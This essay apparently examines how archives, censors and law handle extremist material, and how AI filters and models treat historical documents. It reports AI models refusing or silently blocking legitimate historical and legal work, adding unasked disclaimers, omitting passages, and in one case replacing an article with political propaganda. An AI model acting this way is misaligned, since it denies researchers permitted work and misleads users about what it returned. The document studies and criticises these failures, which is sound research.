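The email address is a researcher credential that is easy to check. It shows that someone has a university account, but not why they want the material, and first-year undergraduates have university addresses too. One answer in the FAQ gives .org as an example of an accepted ending, but the fuller list that follows omits it. Anyone can buy a .org address, so accepting all of them would not limit access to researchers. A freelance journalist or a retired academic depends on one busy person reading an email.

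The FAQ still described this system in November 2025. The Jihadi Document Repository, which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and the University of Oslo have run since 2016, uses a slower process. According to its *About the repository*, every applicant has to email their full name, institution and research interests, then wait for approval. This gives staff some idea of why the applicant wants access, which Jihadology's automatic check does not.

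Tech Against Terrorism argues that the login restricts only easy access for people who arguably shouldn't see the material, not anyone's speech. That seems right for Jihadology. The login doesn't affect copies elsewhere, but it stops a respected academic site from being the most convenient place to find the material.

### A ban with exemptions in New Zealand

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He livestreamed the attack and left a manifesto. New Zealand's chief censor, David Shanks, called in both the next day. According to the Classification Office's timeline, he announced a ban on the video on 20 March and on the manifesto on 23 March.

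The office classed both as "objectionable", which makes it an offence to have or share a copy. The Classification Office's *The Great Replacement classification decision* explains that it wanted to keep the manifesto away from people vulnerable to radicalisation. Even journalists who had already downloaded it were told to destroy their copies or apply for permission. Shanks said that quoting excerpts in the news might not break the law, but warned that the attacker had been counting on media coverage, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Alleged Christchurch attacker's manifesto banned*.

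Researchers apply to the chief censor for an exemption under section 44 of the classification law. The Classification Office's *Applying for an exemption to access a restricted publication* asks applicants for their reasons and suggests that they also describe how they will limit any harm. The office keeps the NZ$102.20 fee even if it refuses the exemption.

It rarely does. Between January 2017 and early February 2022 it granted 63 exemptions and declined two, according to the Classification Office's *Official Information Act request* (2022). These cover all kinds of publications, including *Fight Club* for final-year English classes. Of the 63, 47 included the Christchurch manifesto, and ten of those also included the video at some point. The stated purposes of the 47 were:

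| Purpose | Exemptions |
|---|---|
| Academic research | 27 |
| Media reporting | 6 |
| Books and documentaries | 4 |
| Court and coroner's proceedings | 3 |
| Other, such as law reform and advice to government | 7 |

The low number of refusals could mean that the office is generous, or that people with weak reasons don't apply and pay the fee. The office acted quickly at the start, approving an academic and two applicants from the media by 3 April, eleven days after the manifesto ban.

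Most exemptions last a year, and the office has extended many of them. A typical one requires the researcher to keep the manifesto on a password-protected USB stick in a locked drawer, make no other copies, show it to nobody else and delete it when the exemption ends. One media organisation had to name its video file "Shooting – do not use" and get two senior people to authorise any use of it. One student could keep the manifesto in a lockbox at home but had to watch the video at a supervisor's workplace, where it stayed in a locked box.

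The strictest rules apply to the coroner's inquiry, where the people who need to see the material may include relatives of the dead. The coroner decides who needs to watch, and the police keep the video throughout. The Classification Office (2026) confirmed in May that viewings must take place in a safe and supportive environment. Relatives may be watching a family member die, and may need support that a reading room for old newspapers doesn't usually have to plan for.

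The barrister Graeme Edgeler thought the ban too broad and would have preferred a "restricted" classification, which would leave the manifesto available to some people. Price (2019), in *Censor right, but for the wrong reasons*, reports this criticism but agrees with the ban. A historian in Edgeler's permitted group could read the manifesto without asking, whereas under the ban the historian must ask first and then holds written permission specifying what is allowed.

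### The British Library and the Taliban documents

British law offers no such permission, which was one reason the country lost an archive of Taliban material in 2015. Three researchers, Alex Strick van Linschoten, Felix Kuehn and Anand Gopal, had spent years in Afghanistan gathering Taliban newspapers, laws, maps, poems and radio transcripts. Their project digitised an estimated two to three million words and translated them into English. British Library staff sat on its advisory board, and the organisers hoped the library would hold the master copy (Strick van Linschoten, 2015, *AFP covers the Taliban Sources Project*).

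On 28 August 2015 the British Library announced that it would not take the Taliban archive. It recognised the archive's research value but judged that some items could break terrorism law. Copyright was also a concern, according to Library Journal's *British Library Declines Taliban Archive, New Hosts Step Up*. Strick van Linschoten told reporters that the archive contained no bomb recipes (the Gulf Times' *British Library declines Taliban trove out of fear*). The project's consultants complained that the library had reviewed only a list of titles.

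The lawyer Shaheed Fatima thought the refusal predictable. In Just Security's *Self-Censorship Action British Library Rejects Taliban Archive*, she identified three offences that might apply:

- possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist
- publishing statements that encourage terrorism
- giving other people access to a terrorist publication

The second and third require intent or recklessness, and a library would probably have had a defence to all three. But the library could not ask prosecutors for a ruling in advance, and checking millions of words for risky passages would have been slow and expensive. Fatima put more of the blame on the breadth of the law than on the library.

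Clive Walker, a law professor, disagreed. In Just Security's *A Short (Yet Still Forlorn) Reply in the Taliban Sources Project Debate*, he pointed out that Britain had not banned the Taliban as a terrorist organisation, so a further group of offences did not apply. Walker had not seen the documents, but he saw little danger from the remaining offences if the collectors had described the contents accurately. The library's lawyers advised caution, which is understandable when two specialists can't agree on whether a library may hold old newspapers.

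The collection went to Norway, where FFI and the University of Oslo put it online in 2020, free to anyone who signs up, according to the Taliban Sources Project's *About the repository*. That July, Dunn's *The Taliban Sources Project* (2020) pointed readers of a University of Leicester blog to it. British scholars can therefore use the archive from home, even though their national library wouldn't host it. They have to judge the legal risk themselves, because reading a document on a foreign server can still be an offence in Britain.

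In a 2017 article, the researchers used the documents to argue that the Taliban's ideology came from southern Pashtun villages rather than from refugee camps in Pakistan, according to *The Taliban Sources Project* by Incite at Columbia University. The Taliban took power again in 2021, so followers of its old laws and edicts now had a government behind them. This also made the documents more useful to anyone trying to understand how the movement rules.

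### Possession and the academic excuse in Britain

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* contains the offence that worried people most. A person commits it by collecting or possessing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone preparing or committing terrorism, or by viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The person does not need a terrorist purpose, but a reasonable excuse is a defence.

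The courts have limited section 58 to material that gives practical help, so it should not cover a hateful speech with no instructions. Offering that speech to other people might still break separate rules against encouraging terrorism. Many terrorist publications mix instructions with political argument, so an archivist could remove the pages of instructions and hand over the rest. Similarly, a chatbot could translate a group's political arguments but not its advice on explosives.

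In April 2019, Parliament extended the offence in section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 to viewing material online, because the old wording did not cover someone who streamed a video without saving it. It also named academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. The courts had previously held that an innocent explanation was not automatically a reasonable excuse, which left scholars unsure whether their research was one. The social adequacy clause in German law similarly exempts research and reporting.

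The Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* (2025) reports that the police told the government these protections for academics and journalists seemed suitable. The review describes one prosecution for online viewing, in which a person who had watched a bomb-making video was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. By contrast, Dinesson (2022) argues in *(Un)reasonable excuses* that the offence should be clearer and fairer, and is particularly concerned about autistic defendants.

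The new wording plainly covers a historian who reads a manual for a book, but it is less clear that it covers a librarian who stores one for unknown future historians. The 2019 excuse also does not extend to the offence of giving others access to terrorist publications. Universities have filled part of the gap. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* strongly advises staff and students to get ethics approval first and to keep such material in the university's secure storage. Following this advice gives researchers a record of their purpose that predates any questions about it.

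### Deterred researchers and imitators

Rizwaan Sabir was researching terrorism in 2008 when British police arrested him for downloading an al-Qaeda training manual from the US Department of Justice's website. In 2011 the police paid him compensation and apologised. Sabir, who became an academic at Liverpool John Moores University, later said that laws like these make "a climate of fear and self-censorship" inevitable. His arrest and the British Library's refusal are good evidence that uncertain law can deter research. We can't tell from them how often it does, because there is no record of the scholars who chose safer subjects.

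Clear exemptions for research don't ensure that it stays online if software decides what to remove. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online exempts material shared for education, journalism, art or research, and requires an assessment of whether that is the real purpose, according to the EU's rights agency, FRA. Yet Zelin (2023), in *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, found that up to 60% of the extremism researchers surveyed had lost accounts or content to platform takedowns. The respondents were Zelin's peers in the field, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Zelin plausibly attributes the takedowns to companies automating their moderation while governments demanded faster removals. A filter that detects a propaganda video can't easily determine who posted it or why.

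The argument for restricting this material is that some attackers have copied earlier ones. FRA says the Christchurch attack has inspired many other attackers. In May 2022 a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The Classification Office (2022) noted that he left a document naming the Christchurch attacker as a motivation. The office again banned this kind of material and kept the exemption for researchers.

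This is strong evidence that the material can influence violent people, but weaker evidence for locking an archive. New Zealand's ban could not stop anyone in Buffalo from reading the manifesto, and the copies that spread on social media did not come from a university library. Justifying a locked archive would require evidence that attackers or recruiters use archives. The jihadists who recommended Jihadology and the Southport killer's download are examples. Nobody in the dispute over the Taliban newspapers produced similar evidence.

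After the Southport attack, British ministers asked platforms to take down the al-Qaeda manual. TikTok and Meta complied but X declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms*. In April 2026 the government announced that it would legislate against the spread of extreme violent content online.

New Zealand's experience suggests that a strict rule need not deter researchers if they can find out in advance what it allows. Its law on the manifesto is stricter than Britain's, since possession is an offence whether or not the text contains practical instructions. But a researcher there can pay the fee and get a written answer, while one in Britain must rely on a defence that is tested only after a charge. The New Zealand process also gives a government office the name of everyone who asks to read a terrorist's manifesto, which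 is uncomfortably close to the list of people requesting communist mail that the US Supreme Court objected to in *Lamont*.

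## AI tools that block historical documents

When Tekgürler asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate an eighteenth-century prisoner's memoir, a safety filter blocked almost a quarter of the sentences. The memoir is a harmless record of what happened to its writer, Osman Agha, and an English translation has been on sale since 2021. Nobody has a good reason to restrict it, whereas some people would have welcomed a block on a Nazi newspaper.

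Historians lose more from such blocks as the tools improve. According to Carleton College's *AI Approaches to Handwriting Transcription*, Gemini 3.0 is already impressively accurate at transcribing historical handwriting, partly because it can use context to work out difficult words.

### 755 sentences from an Ottoman memoir

Osman Agha spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria in the late seventeenth century and finished his memoir in May 1724. Tekgürler matched the Ottoman Turkish text with the published English translation, which gave 755 pairs of sentences. The experiment then went like this:

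1. Tekgürler sent the 755 Ottoman sentences to Gemini one at a time, using code adapted from Google's own translation example. Gemini returned no translation for 208 of them.
2. Models sometimes fail for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent those 208 again. Another 34 came back translated, which left 174, or 23% of the total.
3. Tekgürler repeated both steps with 1,699 sentences from a German translation of the memoir. This time 363 failed at the first attempt, and 327 blocked sentences (19%) remained after the second.

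Tekgürler used the German run to test whether the language was causing the blocks, since Ottoman Turkish is extinct and has little text online, and Gemini might have read it poorly. The filter blocked a similar share of the German sentences, which suggests that it was reacting mainly to what Osman Agha described. Poor translation wasn't the reason either, as Gemini 1.5 scored higher on a standard measure of overlap with a human translation than every other model Tekgürler tried except Claude Sonnet 3.7.

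The filter scores a text separately for the probability and the severity of each kind of harm. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, says that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second sentence more severe. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Google sorts them into negligible, low, medium and high. Developers choose a threshold, such as medium. In the cloud version of the service, the filter can block a text if either score reaches that threshold, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*.

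The totals below are sums of Tekgürler's figures by category. They come to more than 174 and 327 because the filter could flag one sentence in several categories.

| Category | What Google means by it | Blocked Ottoman sentences | Blocked German sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Threats, bullying or abuse aimed at another person | 130 | 184 |
| Hate speech | Harmful comments about people's identity | 58 | 74 |
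| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content | 50 | 138 |
| Dangerous content | Promoting or enabling access to harmful goods or activities | 41 | 79 |

Three quarters of the blocked Ottoman sentences were flagged as harassment, although everyone in the memoir died long ago. Sentences flagged for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were most common near the beginning, where Osman Agha is captured, and near the end, where he escapes in disguise. Those flagged as sexually explicit clustered in passages about his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman.

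When the filter blocks a response, it deletes the text and returns an empty field with a short code. A program working through hundreds of sentences can treat this as an error and move on to the next sentence, so a historian might not notice the gap. Tekgürler points out that a missing sentence in a long document is easier to overlook than a mistake in a translation.

### A beating, a pair of shackles and a blacksmith

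The filter flagged only one Ottoman sentence under all four categories. In it, Osman Agha describes how his captor beat him for as long as he liked, sent him to a blacksmith's workshop for a pair of shackles and then jailed him. The filter gave the sentence a medium severity score of 0.637 for sexual content, although nothing in it is sexual.

Tekgürler blames the word *kerhâne* for the block. It means a brothel in modern Turkish, but in Ottoman Turkish it meant any kind of workplace, and here it refers to the blacksmith's. The filter, a less capable program than Gemini, had kept Gemini from translating the text. Once Tekgürler turned the filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

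Other blocked sentences report violence from the victims' side. In one, a speaker accuses a man of sexually assaulting a young woman who now fears she is pregnant. The filter gave it a severity score of 0.867 for sexually explicit content. In another, Austrian officers shoot some of their own soldiers for robbing and killing Muslims. Its severity scores were low (0.282 for harassment and 0.357 for hate speech), but the filter blocked it because its probability scores were above 0.6.

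Turning the filter off did not unblock every sentence. One passage describes a sexual encounter with a 15-year-old girl, and Tekgürler traced the remaining block to her age. Gemini also failed to translate a short test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl reports being sexually assaulted. Google has good reasons for not letting anyone switch off its child-safety protections, but a lawyer or charity worker translating a young victim's statement could run into the same block.

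### Can a model tell use from mention?

Osman Agha's filter had trouble distinguishing a description of harm from harm itself. Gligorić and colleagues tested a closely related skill, telling use from mention, on hateful statements paired with expert-written rebuttals.

GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the mentions as uses, though the sample was small and the margin of error was nearly nine percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 7% of the mentions, but it missed 20% of the real uses, compared with 4% for GPT-4. The model that was better at catching hate speech was therefore also more likely to flag people who were arguing against it. Explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt reduced the errors.

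Older software built specifically to detect hate speech did worse. One widely used program labelled 24% of the rebuttals as hateful, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Mistaking quoted hate speech for the writer's own may be a small problem in everyday moderation. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity of online replies that opposed hate speech, then removed the quoted passages, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and measured again. The average toxicity hardly changed, probably because few replies repeated hateful language. But almost everything a historian copies from a propaganda collection is quotation. A filter that handles quotations badly could have a low error rate on social media and still fail constantly on an edition of *Mein Kampf*.

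These language models are now old, but a similar mistake turned up more recently. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) had models identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. Some of the interviews contained a racial slur that the speakers had not meant as an insult, and the models almost always refused when it was present.

### From incidents to regular testing

Much of the evidence consists of individual incidents, because most historians who run into a block don't conduct an experiment. In July 2025, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, both at the University of Leeds, described researchers who wanted a poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies" for a conference they were preparing. The AI system flagged the word "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies" instead.

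In Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson's other example, the abandoned Nazi document, the tool was Gemini Advanced, which said it was unable to complete the task. They don't identify the document or report whether anyone tried again. A retry would have been worth making, since a second attempt recovered 34 of Tekgürler's sentences. The two incidents show that blocks interrupt legitimate work, but not how often, and they acknowledge that "we have no idea how much suppression" is occurring. They ask for an override for verified researchers and want companies to recruit humanities scholars to test models before release.

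Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tried to measure how often models refuse and whether this changes. Their system, AI Watchman, used 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics. Every two weeks, it prompted several models to repeat each article word for word. This task resembles a historian's use of a transcription tool, since the model already has the whole text and only needs to reproduce it. AI Watchman also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation filter every week.

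| System | Articles refused or flagged, summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

The rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31% of the articles on topics politically sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the moderation filter's flags, although OpenAI has said neutral descriptions of violence are acceptable. The flagged articles included one on human rights violations in Turkmenistan and one describing the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

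GPT-5 refused less often, but some of its refusals would hinder anyone studying propaganda. It refused to repeat the encyclopedia article "Ethnic stereotype" word for word because the text contained derogatory stereotypes, although an article on that subject has to mention some. It offered a neutral summary instead.

AI Watchman also recorded changes that no company had announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues then requested "History of abortion" 100 times, and GPT-5 refused every time, though it refused none of their requests for an unrelated article. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but the researchers could not establish a connection. The percentages are also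 based on so few articles that the two new refusals alone raised GPT-5's rate for the abortion category from zero to 20%.

A historian could therefore find that a model transcribes a document one month and refuses to the next. Nobody can check later what an earlier version would have done, which is why the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for testing models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics. Dai and colleagues estimated that a year of weekly tests on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost between $11,000 and $14,000 in fees.

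### Answers that change or omit history

AI Watchman's percentages include only open refusals. Models also cut graphic passages, gave a summary instead of the text, or agreed to repeat an article and stopped partway. DeepSeek once replaced an article about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues call these strategies deceptive. That is fair for the Taiwan answer but too harsh for a clearly labeled summary, since the user can see what is missing and ask again.

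An AI tool can also respond to a question without answering it. In *LLMs for Historical Scholarship*, Meding and Daugs describe a school chatbot that played Anne Frank. When a user asked who was responsible for her death, the chatbot recommended learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame". The company presumably wanted to keep hatred out of the classroom, but the chatbot's answer left the perpetrators out of a lesson about the Holocaust.

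Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarise interviews that Holocaust survivors had recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995, and looked for omissions. One interview was with Luisa D., who was seven when her mother cut her own finger to give her dying child a few drops of blood. ChatGPT left this out, according to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*. Burzlaff argues that such systems smooth over the contradictions and silences that historians need to preserve.

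The omission is serious, because a reader who saw only the summary would miss the detail that best conveys what the family went through. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT tends to leave out disturbing material, since every summary leaves things out and ChatGPT may have dropped the passage to save space. To find out, someone would need to compare many ChatGPT summaries with ones of the same length written by historians.

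*Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) made a larger comparison on a much less emotional subject, the weather. Creanga and Dinu gave six models 702 quotations from historical German sources, dating from 1500 to 2000, and asked them to rate how cold or warm each month was on a scale from −3 to +3. They then compared the answers with ratings by climate historians.

All six models, on average, rated months before 1800 as too cold and later months as too warm. The effect was modest, at 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, but part of any warming found by comparing centuries would come from the model. Some individual errors were large. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a score of +2.5 to a report of an ice jam in January 1942, when the correct rating was −3.

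Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models apply present-day assumptions to old texts. They removed years and other explicit date markers from the quotations and retested four of the models, and the trend hardly changed. The result is inconclusive, because old spellings such as *schney* for *Schnee* (snow) could still have revealed a text's approximate age.

Neither Burzlaff's omission nor the temperature error is clearly linked to safety rules, so loosening a filter would probably fix neither. A historian also has less reason to check other sources after a fluent answer than after a refusal.

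### Have the blocks gone away?

The simplest reply to Tekgürler is that developers can turn the filters off. Google now leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because it considers the models safe enough without them for most purposes. Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the Ottoman experiment on a model from 2026. A current Gemini model would probably translate the sentence about the shackles and most of the others.

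That is an improvement, but it doesn't help everyone. Google's instructions are for developers who connect their own programs to Gemini, while the Nazi document failed in Gemini Advanced, a chat product. A model can also refuse on its own, and no setting turns that off. These refusals are harder to study than filter blocks. Tekgürler could identify the categories behind each block because the filter returned its scores, but Google provides no scores when the filter is off.

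The closest thing to a repeat on newer models comes from Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court uses AI to draft translations and summaries. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the most disturbing passages from the court's public criminal rulings, mostly about sexual offences. They turned these into 5,200 requests in four languages and sent each three times to five models that anyone can download and run.

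The results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3 never refused and never added a warning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7% of the translations. Google's Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it added a disclaimer to 26.5% of its translations. Wuhrmann and colleagues object to the disclaimers because court staff could see them as an attempt to influence their view of a case. A historian could delete a disclaimer from a translation, but only after noticing that it wasn't in the original.

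Refusal rates also varied with language. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Both models that regularly refused did so more often when the instructions were in the same language as the disturbing text. If this holds elsewhere, the historian with the 1938 *Stürmer* article would be less likely to be refused with a request in English than with one in German. Refusals were also partly random, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

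Another reply is that refusals have fallen in general. Wuhrmann and colleagues report that current models have largely solved XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. AI Watchman also found fewer refusals in GPT-5 than in GPT-4.1, but most of that fall was in refusals attributed to the length of the article. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models refused a little over 1% of the articles. Length may not always have been the real reason, though. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of the Uyghurs, citing its length, but repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

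Refusals are still very common in some subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on biology research questions and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the questions that the researchers had written to be plainly legitimate. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused these more often than the borderline ones. Companies have particular reasons to be cautious about biology, so these figures can't be applied to history. A model's record in one subject is also a poor guide to its record in another. Llama 3.3 was among the most permissive models on biology, but it refused about 7% of the Swiss requests.

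Explaining the purpose of a request reduces refusals in some models. In a smaller test on Llama 3.3, a single sentence telling the model that it was working for the court halved the refusals. A longer instruction that explicitly allowed sensitive content reduced refusals less, though it cut the number of disclaimers. In the gun violence study, the researchers also said they were asking as researchers, and the models still refused 44% of their requests on average.

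## Language models trained only on old texts

Some researchers build vintage language models, trained only on text published before a chosen date, because they want a model that produces the kind of text a commercial chatbot declines to repeat. A model with a cutoff at the end of 1930 should contain no information about the Second World War, the Holocaust or the American civil rights movement. Its training data includes many writers who took racial hierarchy for granted, and it can produce similar text.

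### What historians want from them

Historians know how events turned out, which makes it hard for them to reconstruct what people expected at the time. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, gives the example of the Munich Agreement of 1938, which nobody can now study without knowing about the war and the Holocaust. Modern language models have the same problem because they learned from text about the later events. Göttlich and colleagues, who are building a vintage model at the University of Zurich, argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight.

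Kocur (2026), an independent researcher in Warsaw, tested something similar with Polish spelling in *Wieszcz-XIX*. He trained three small models on text from 1800 to 1918, when many printers still used *-cya* in words that later Polish spells with *-cja*. Two modern Polish models used the later spelling more than 96% of the time, even when the prompt was labelled as a 1905 newspaper excerpt in the old spelling. Adding four sample passages reduced this to 45% for one model and 77% for the other. With the same passages, the largest Wieszcz-XIX model used the later spelling only 3% of the time. The two modern models were small and could only continue a text, so a current chatbot would probably do better, but it would still contain information about events after 1905.

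Wieszcz-XIX seems to lack information about events later than its training texts. When Kocur had it complete a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one.

To keep a model ignorant of later events, developers have to exclude later writing from the training text, but the dates in library catalogues are unreliable. Kocur found the word "Hitler" in 331 documents supposedly from 1918 or earlier, and removed 3,733 documents in total, including some duplicates. The developers of Talkie, an English model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, were less successful. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) acknowledge that the model knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

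They list modern introductions and footnotes to old documents among the sources of such leaks. Someone building a German model with a 1930 cutoff could therefore use an original copy of *Mein Kampf*, but would have to exclude the Munich edition because its notes describe the Holocaust. The developer of a vintage model has to remove the explanations that archives and publishers add.

### Why they repeat old prejudices

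A language model learns to continue a text the way its training texts usually do. Kocur gave two of the Polish models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller model's text described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure in the antisemitism of the time. The larger model produced what looked like a sober demographic analysis.

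Commercial companies discourage this sort of output with further training on modern conversations and judgements. Developers of vintage models mostly avoid such training because it would bring in modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and other books from before 1931 to teach Talkie to converse. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score how well Talkie followed instructions. They concede that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period.

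The Zurich team defends the prejudice in its model as "a crucial feature", because historians need to understand how people expressed racist and misogynist views and made them seem normal. Kocur similarly argues that suppressing such output would make the Polish models less useful for research. Archivists keep offensive captions in the catalogue for the same reason, but it is a weaker reason for a model, because the model's output is new text rather than a record of what somebody wrote.

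In its demographic analysis of Galicia, the model put the number of foreign Jews in the province at about 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there at 82,000. The model made these figures up, so a historian who quoted them as nineteenth-century statistics would be wrong. The passage is useful as evidence of how the Polish press wrote about Jews, but only in a general way, because nobody can name its author or date.

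A model's prejudices also depend on which texts survived and which libraries scanned them. Almost four fifths of the Polish text came from one digital library in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents were newspaper or magazine issues. Labels such as "from 1930" can also mislead. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the last year of Talkie's training text. An answer could draw on attitudes that were already old-fashioned by then.

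### Three release decisions

Developers can let other people use a model in two main ways. They can publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or they can run it on their own servers and let people talk to it through a website. The developers of three vintage models made different choices:

| | Ranke-4B | Talkie | Wieszcz-XIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or released | December 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
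| Parameters | 4 billion | 13 billion | 349 million in the largest |
| Last year of training text | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 1930 | 1918 |
| Weights | Promised, but not public by May 2026 | Open to anyone | Open to anyone, with terms of use |
| Public chat | None announced | Yes, with a filter added later | None, and Kocur advises against an unfiltered one |

The Zurich team named its model Ranke-4B after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past "as it actually was". In the announcement, the team invited readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913, and promised a "responsible access framework" meant to let scholars use the models and keep others from misusing them. Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were excited by the idea but annoyed that access would be restricted.

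Replies there that appear to come from the team said it wanted to stop people from misrepresenting the project by pointing to racist outputs, and asked for ideas on how to open the models more widely without that risk. One reader answered that anyone could already misrepresent the project using its published sample answers. That is a good objection to this reason for restricting access, but it wouldn't answer a concern about people using the model to mass-produce propaganda.

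The team doesn't seem to have kept its promise. daily.dev, a news site for developers, reported that the project would publish its training data, code and models and set up the access framework. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a page that tracks the project's online repository, still listed all of these as unavailable and showed no changes for five months. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced another vintage model that June and compared it with four openly released ones, which did not include Ranke-4B. Ranke-4B doesn't appear to have been released since. Researchers therefore can't apply to use it, although they can apply to New Zealand's censor for a terrorist's manifesto, which is far more dangerous.

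Talkie's developers made the opposite choice and put the weights online at the same time as they opened a public chat. Levine, a former financial historian, released the model on 27 April with Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Radford, GPT-2's main author at OpenAI. In a short notice at the end of their announcement, they warned that Talkie "can produce outputs that will be offensive to users". They later added a filter to the chat. It hides a flagged answer behind a message that the content is potentially inappropriate, with a button labelled "Show it anyway".

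The filter works only on the developers' own website. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, talkie's weights come with a licence that allows almost any use, and other people have already adapted them. *Talkie 1930 13B Instruct*, by a user called warshanks, provides a version for Apple computers. The description on another copy covers the etiquette manuals and the training method but doesn't warn about offensive content. The notice was easy to separate from the model, like the loose sheet around the *Zeitungszeugen* newspapers.

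Kocur published the weights of all three Polish models and the text they learned from, together with terms of use and a statement about their content, but recommends against offering the models as a public chat without a filter and "visible framing", meaning an explanation that users can't overlook. Kocur considers a documented model in a researcher's hands "a different thing from an interactive system" that might produce antisemitic sentences for a member of the public who never asked for them.

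### Weights for researchers and a chat for the public

This distinction is a loose form of tiered access. Most casual users won't run Talkie at home, because they would have to download a file of more than 26 gigabytes and know how to use it. But nobody checks who downloads it or why. A neo-Nazi with some programming experience can get the weights as easily as a historian, whereas at Würzburg's library both would have to show an identity document and sign a declaration.

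If something goes wrong, the operator of a public chat can add an explanation, change the filter or close the site. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or stop anyone from removing a filter. A chat is the better place for explanation because it reaches far more people but stays under the developer's control. Publishing the weights makes more sense if the main aim is research and the developer accepts that some people will misuse them.

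Withholding the weights also gives limited protection, because other people can build their own models. Kocur trained all three Polish models on one rented graphics card in six days, for about $104. That figure excludes the work of collecting and cleaning the text, and the models are much weaker than Talkie. Still, the old newspapers are in public libraries, and developers have made vintage models in several languages, including a classical Chinese one described in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

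### How often the Polish model produced prejudice

Kocur tried to measure how often the largest Polish model writes something prejudiced without being prompted to. The model wrote 2,577 continuations of openings from period documents, and none of the openings mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. A keyword search found that 320 of the continuations (12.42%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged three to be prejudiced.

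If those 32 were typical, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced. But three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of prejudiced texts among the flagged ones is seven times the lower end. The program only looked for national, ethnic and religious groups, so the count leaves out prejudice against women, which was also common in the Polish press. Even at a rate of 1%, people using a busy public chat would probably come across prejudiced passages every day.

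Kocur also gave five current AI models the same written definition of prejudice and 301 continuations flagged by an earlier version of the word list. The strictest model judged 39.9% of them prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3%. If a developer used one of these models to filter a public chat, the strictest would hide about 120 of the passages and the most lenient about 19.

Clearer instructions did little to reduce the disagreement. Kocur amended the definition so that the models would stop marking cut-off fragments as unclear, and "unclear" verdicts from the four models given the new version fell from 101 to 27. Yet no model's rate of prejudice verdicts changed by more than 1.7 percentage points. The disagreement was evidently about what counts as prejudice in an old newspaper.

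The evidence doesn't show which of the five was right. On the 27 passages that Kocur also read, their agreement with Kocur ranged from barely better than chance to moderate. Kocur was the only human reader, and a single changed verdict would have shifted these scores noticeably. Several historians would need to read a few hundred passages independently before anyone could choose a filter on good evidence.

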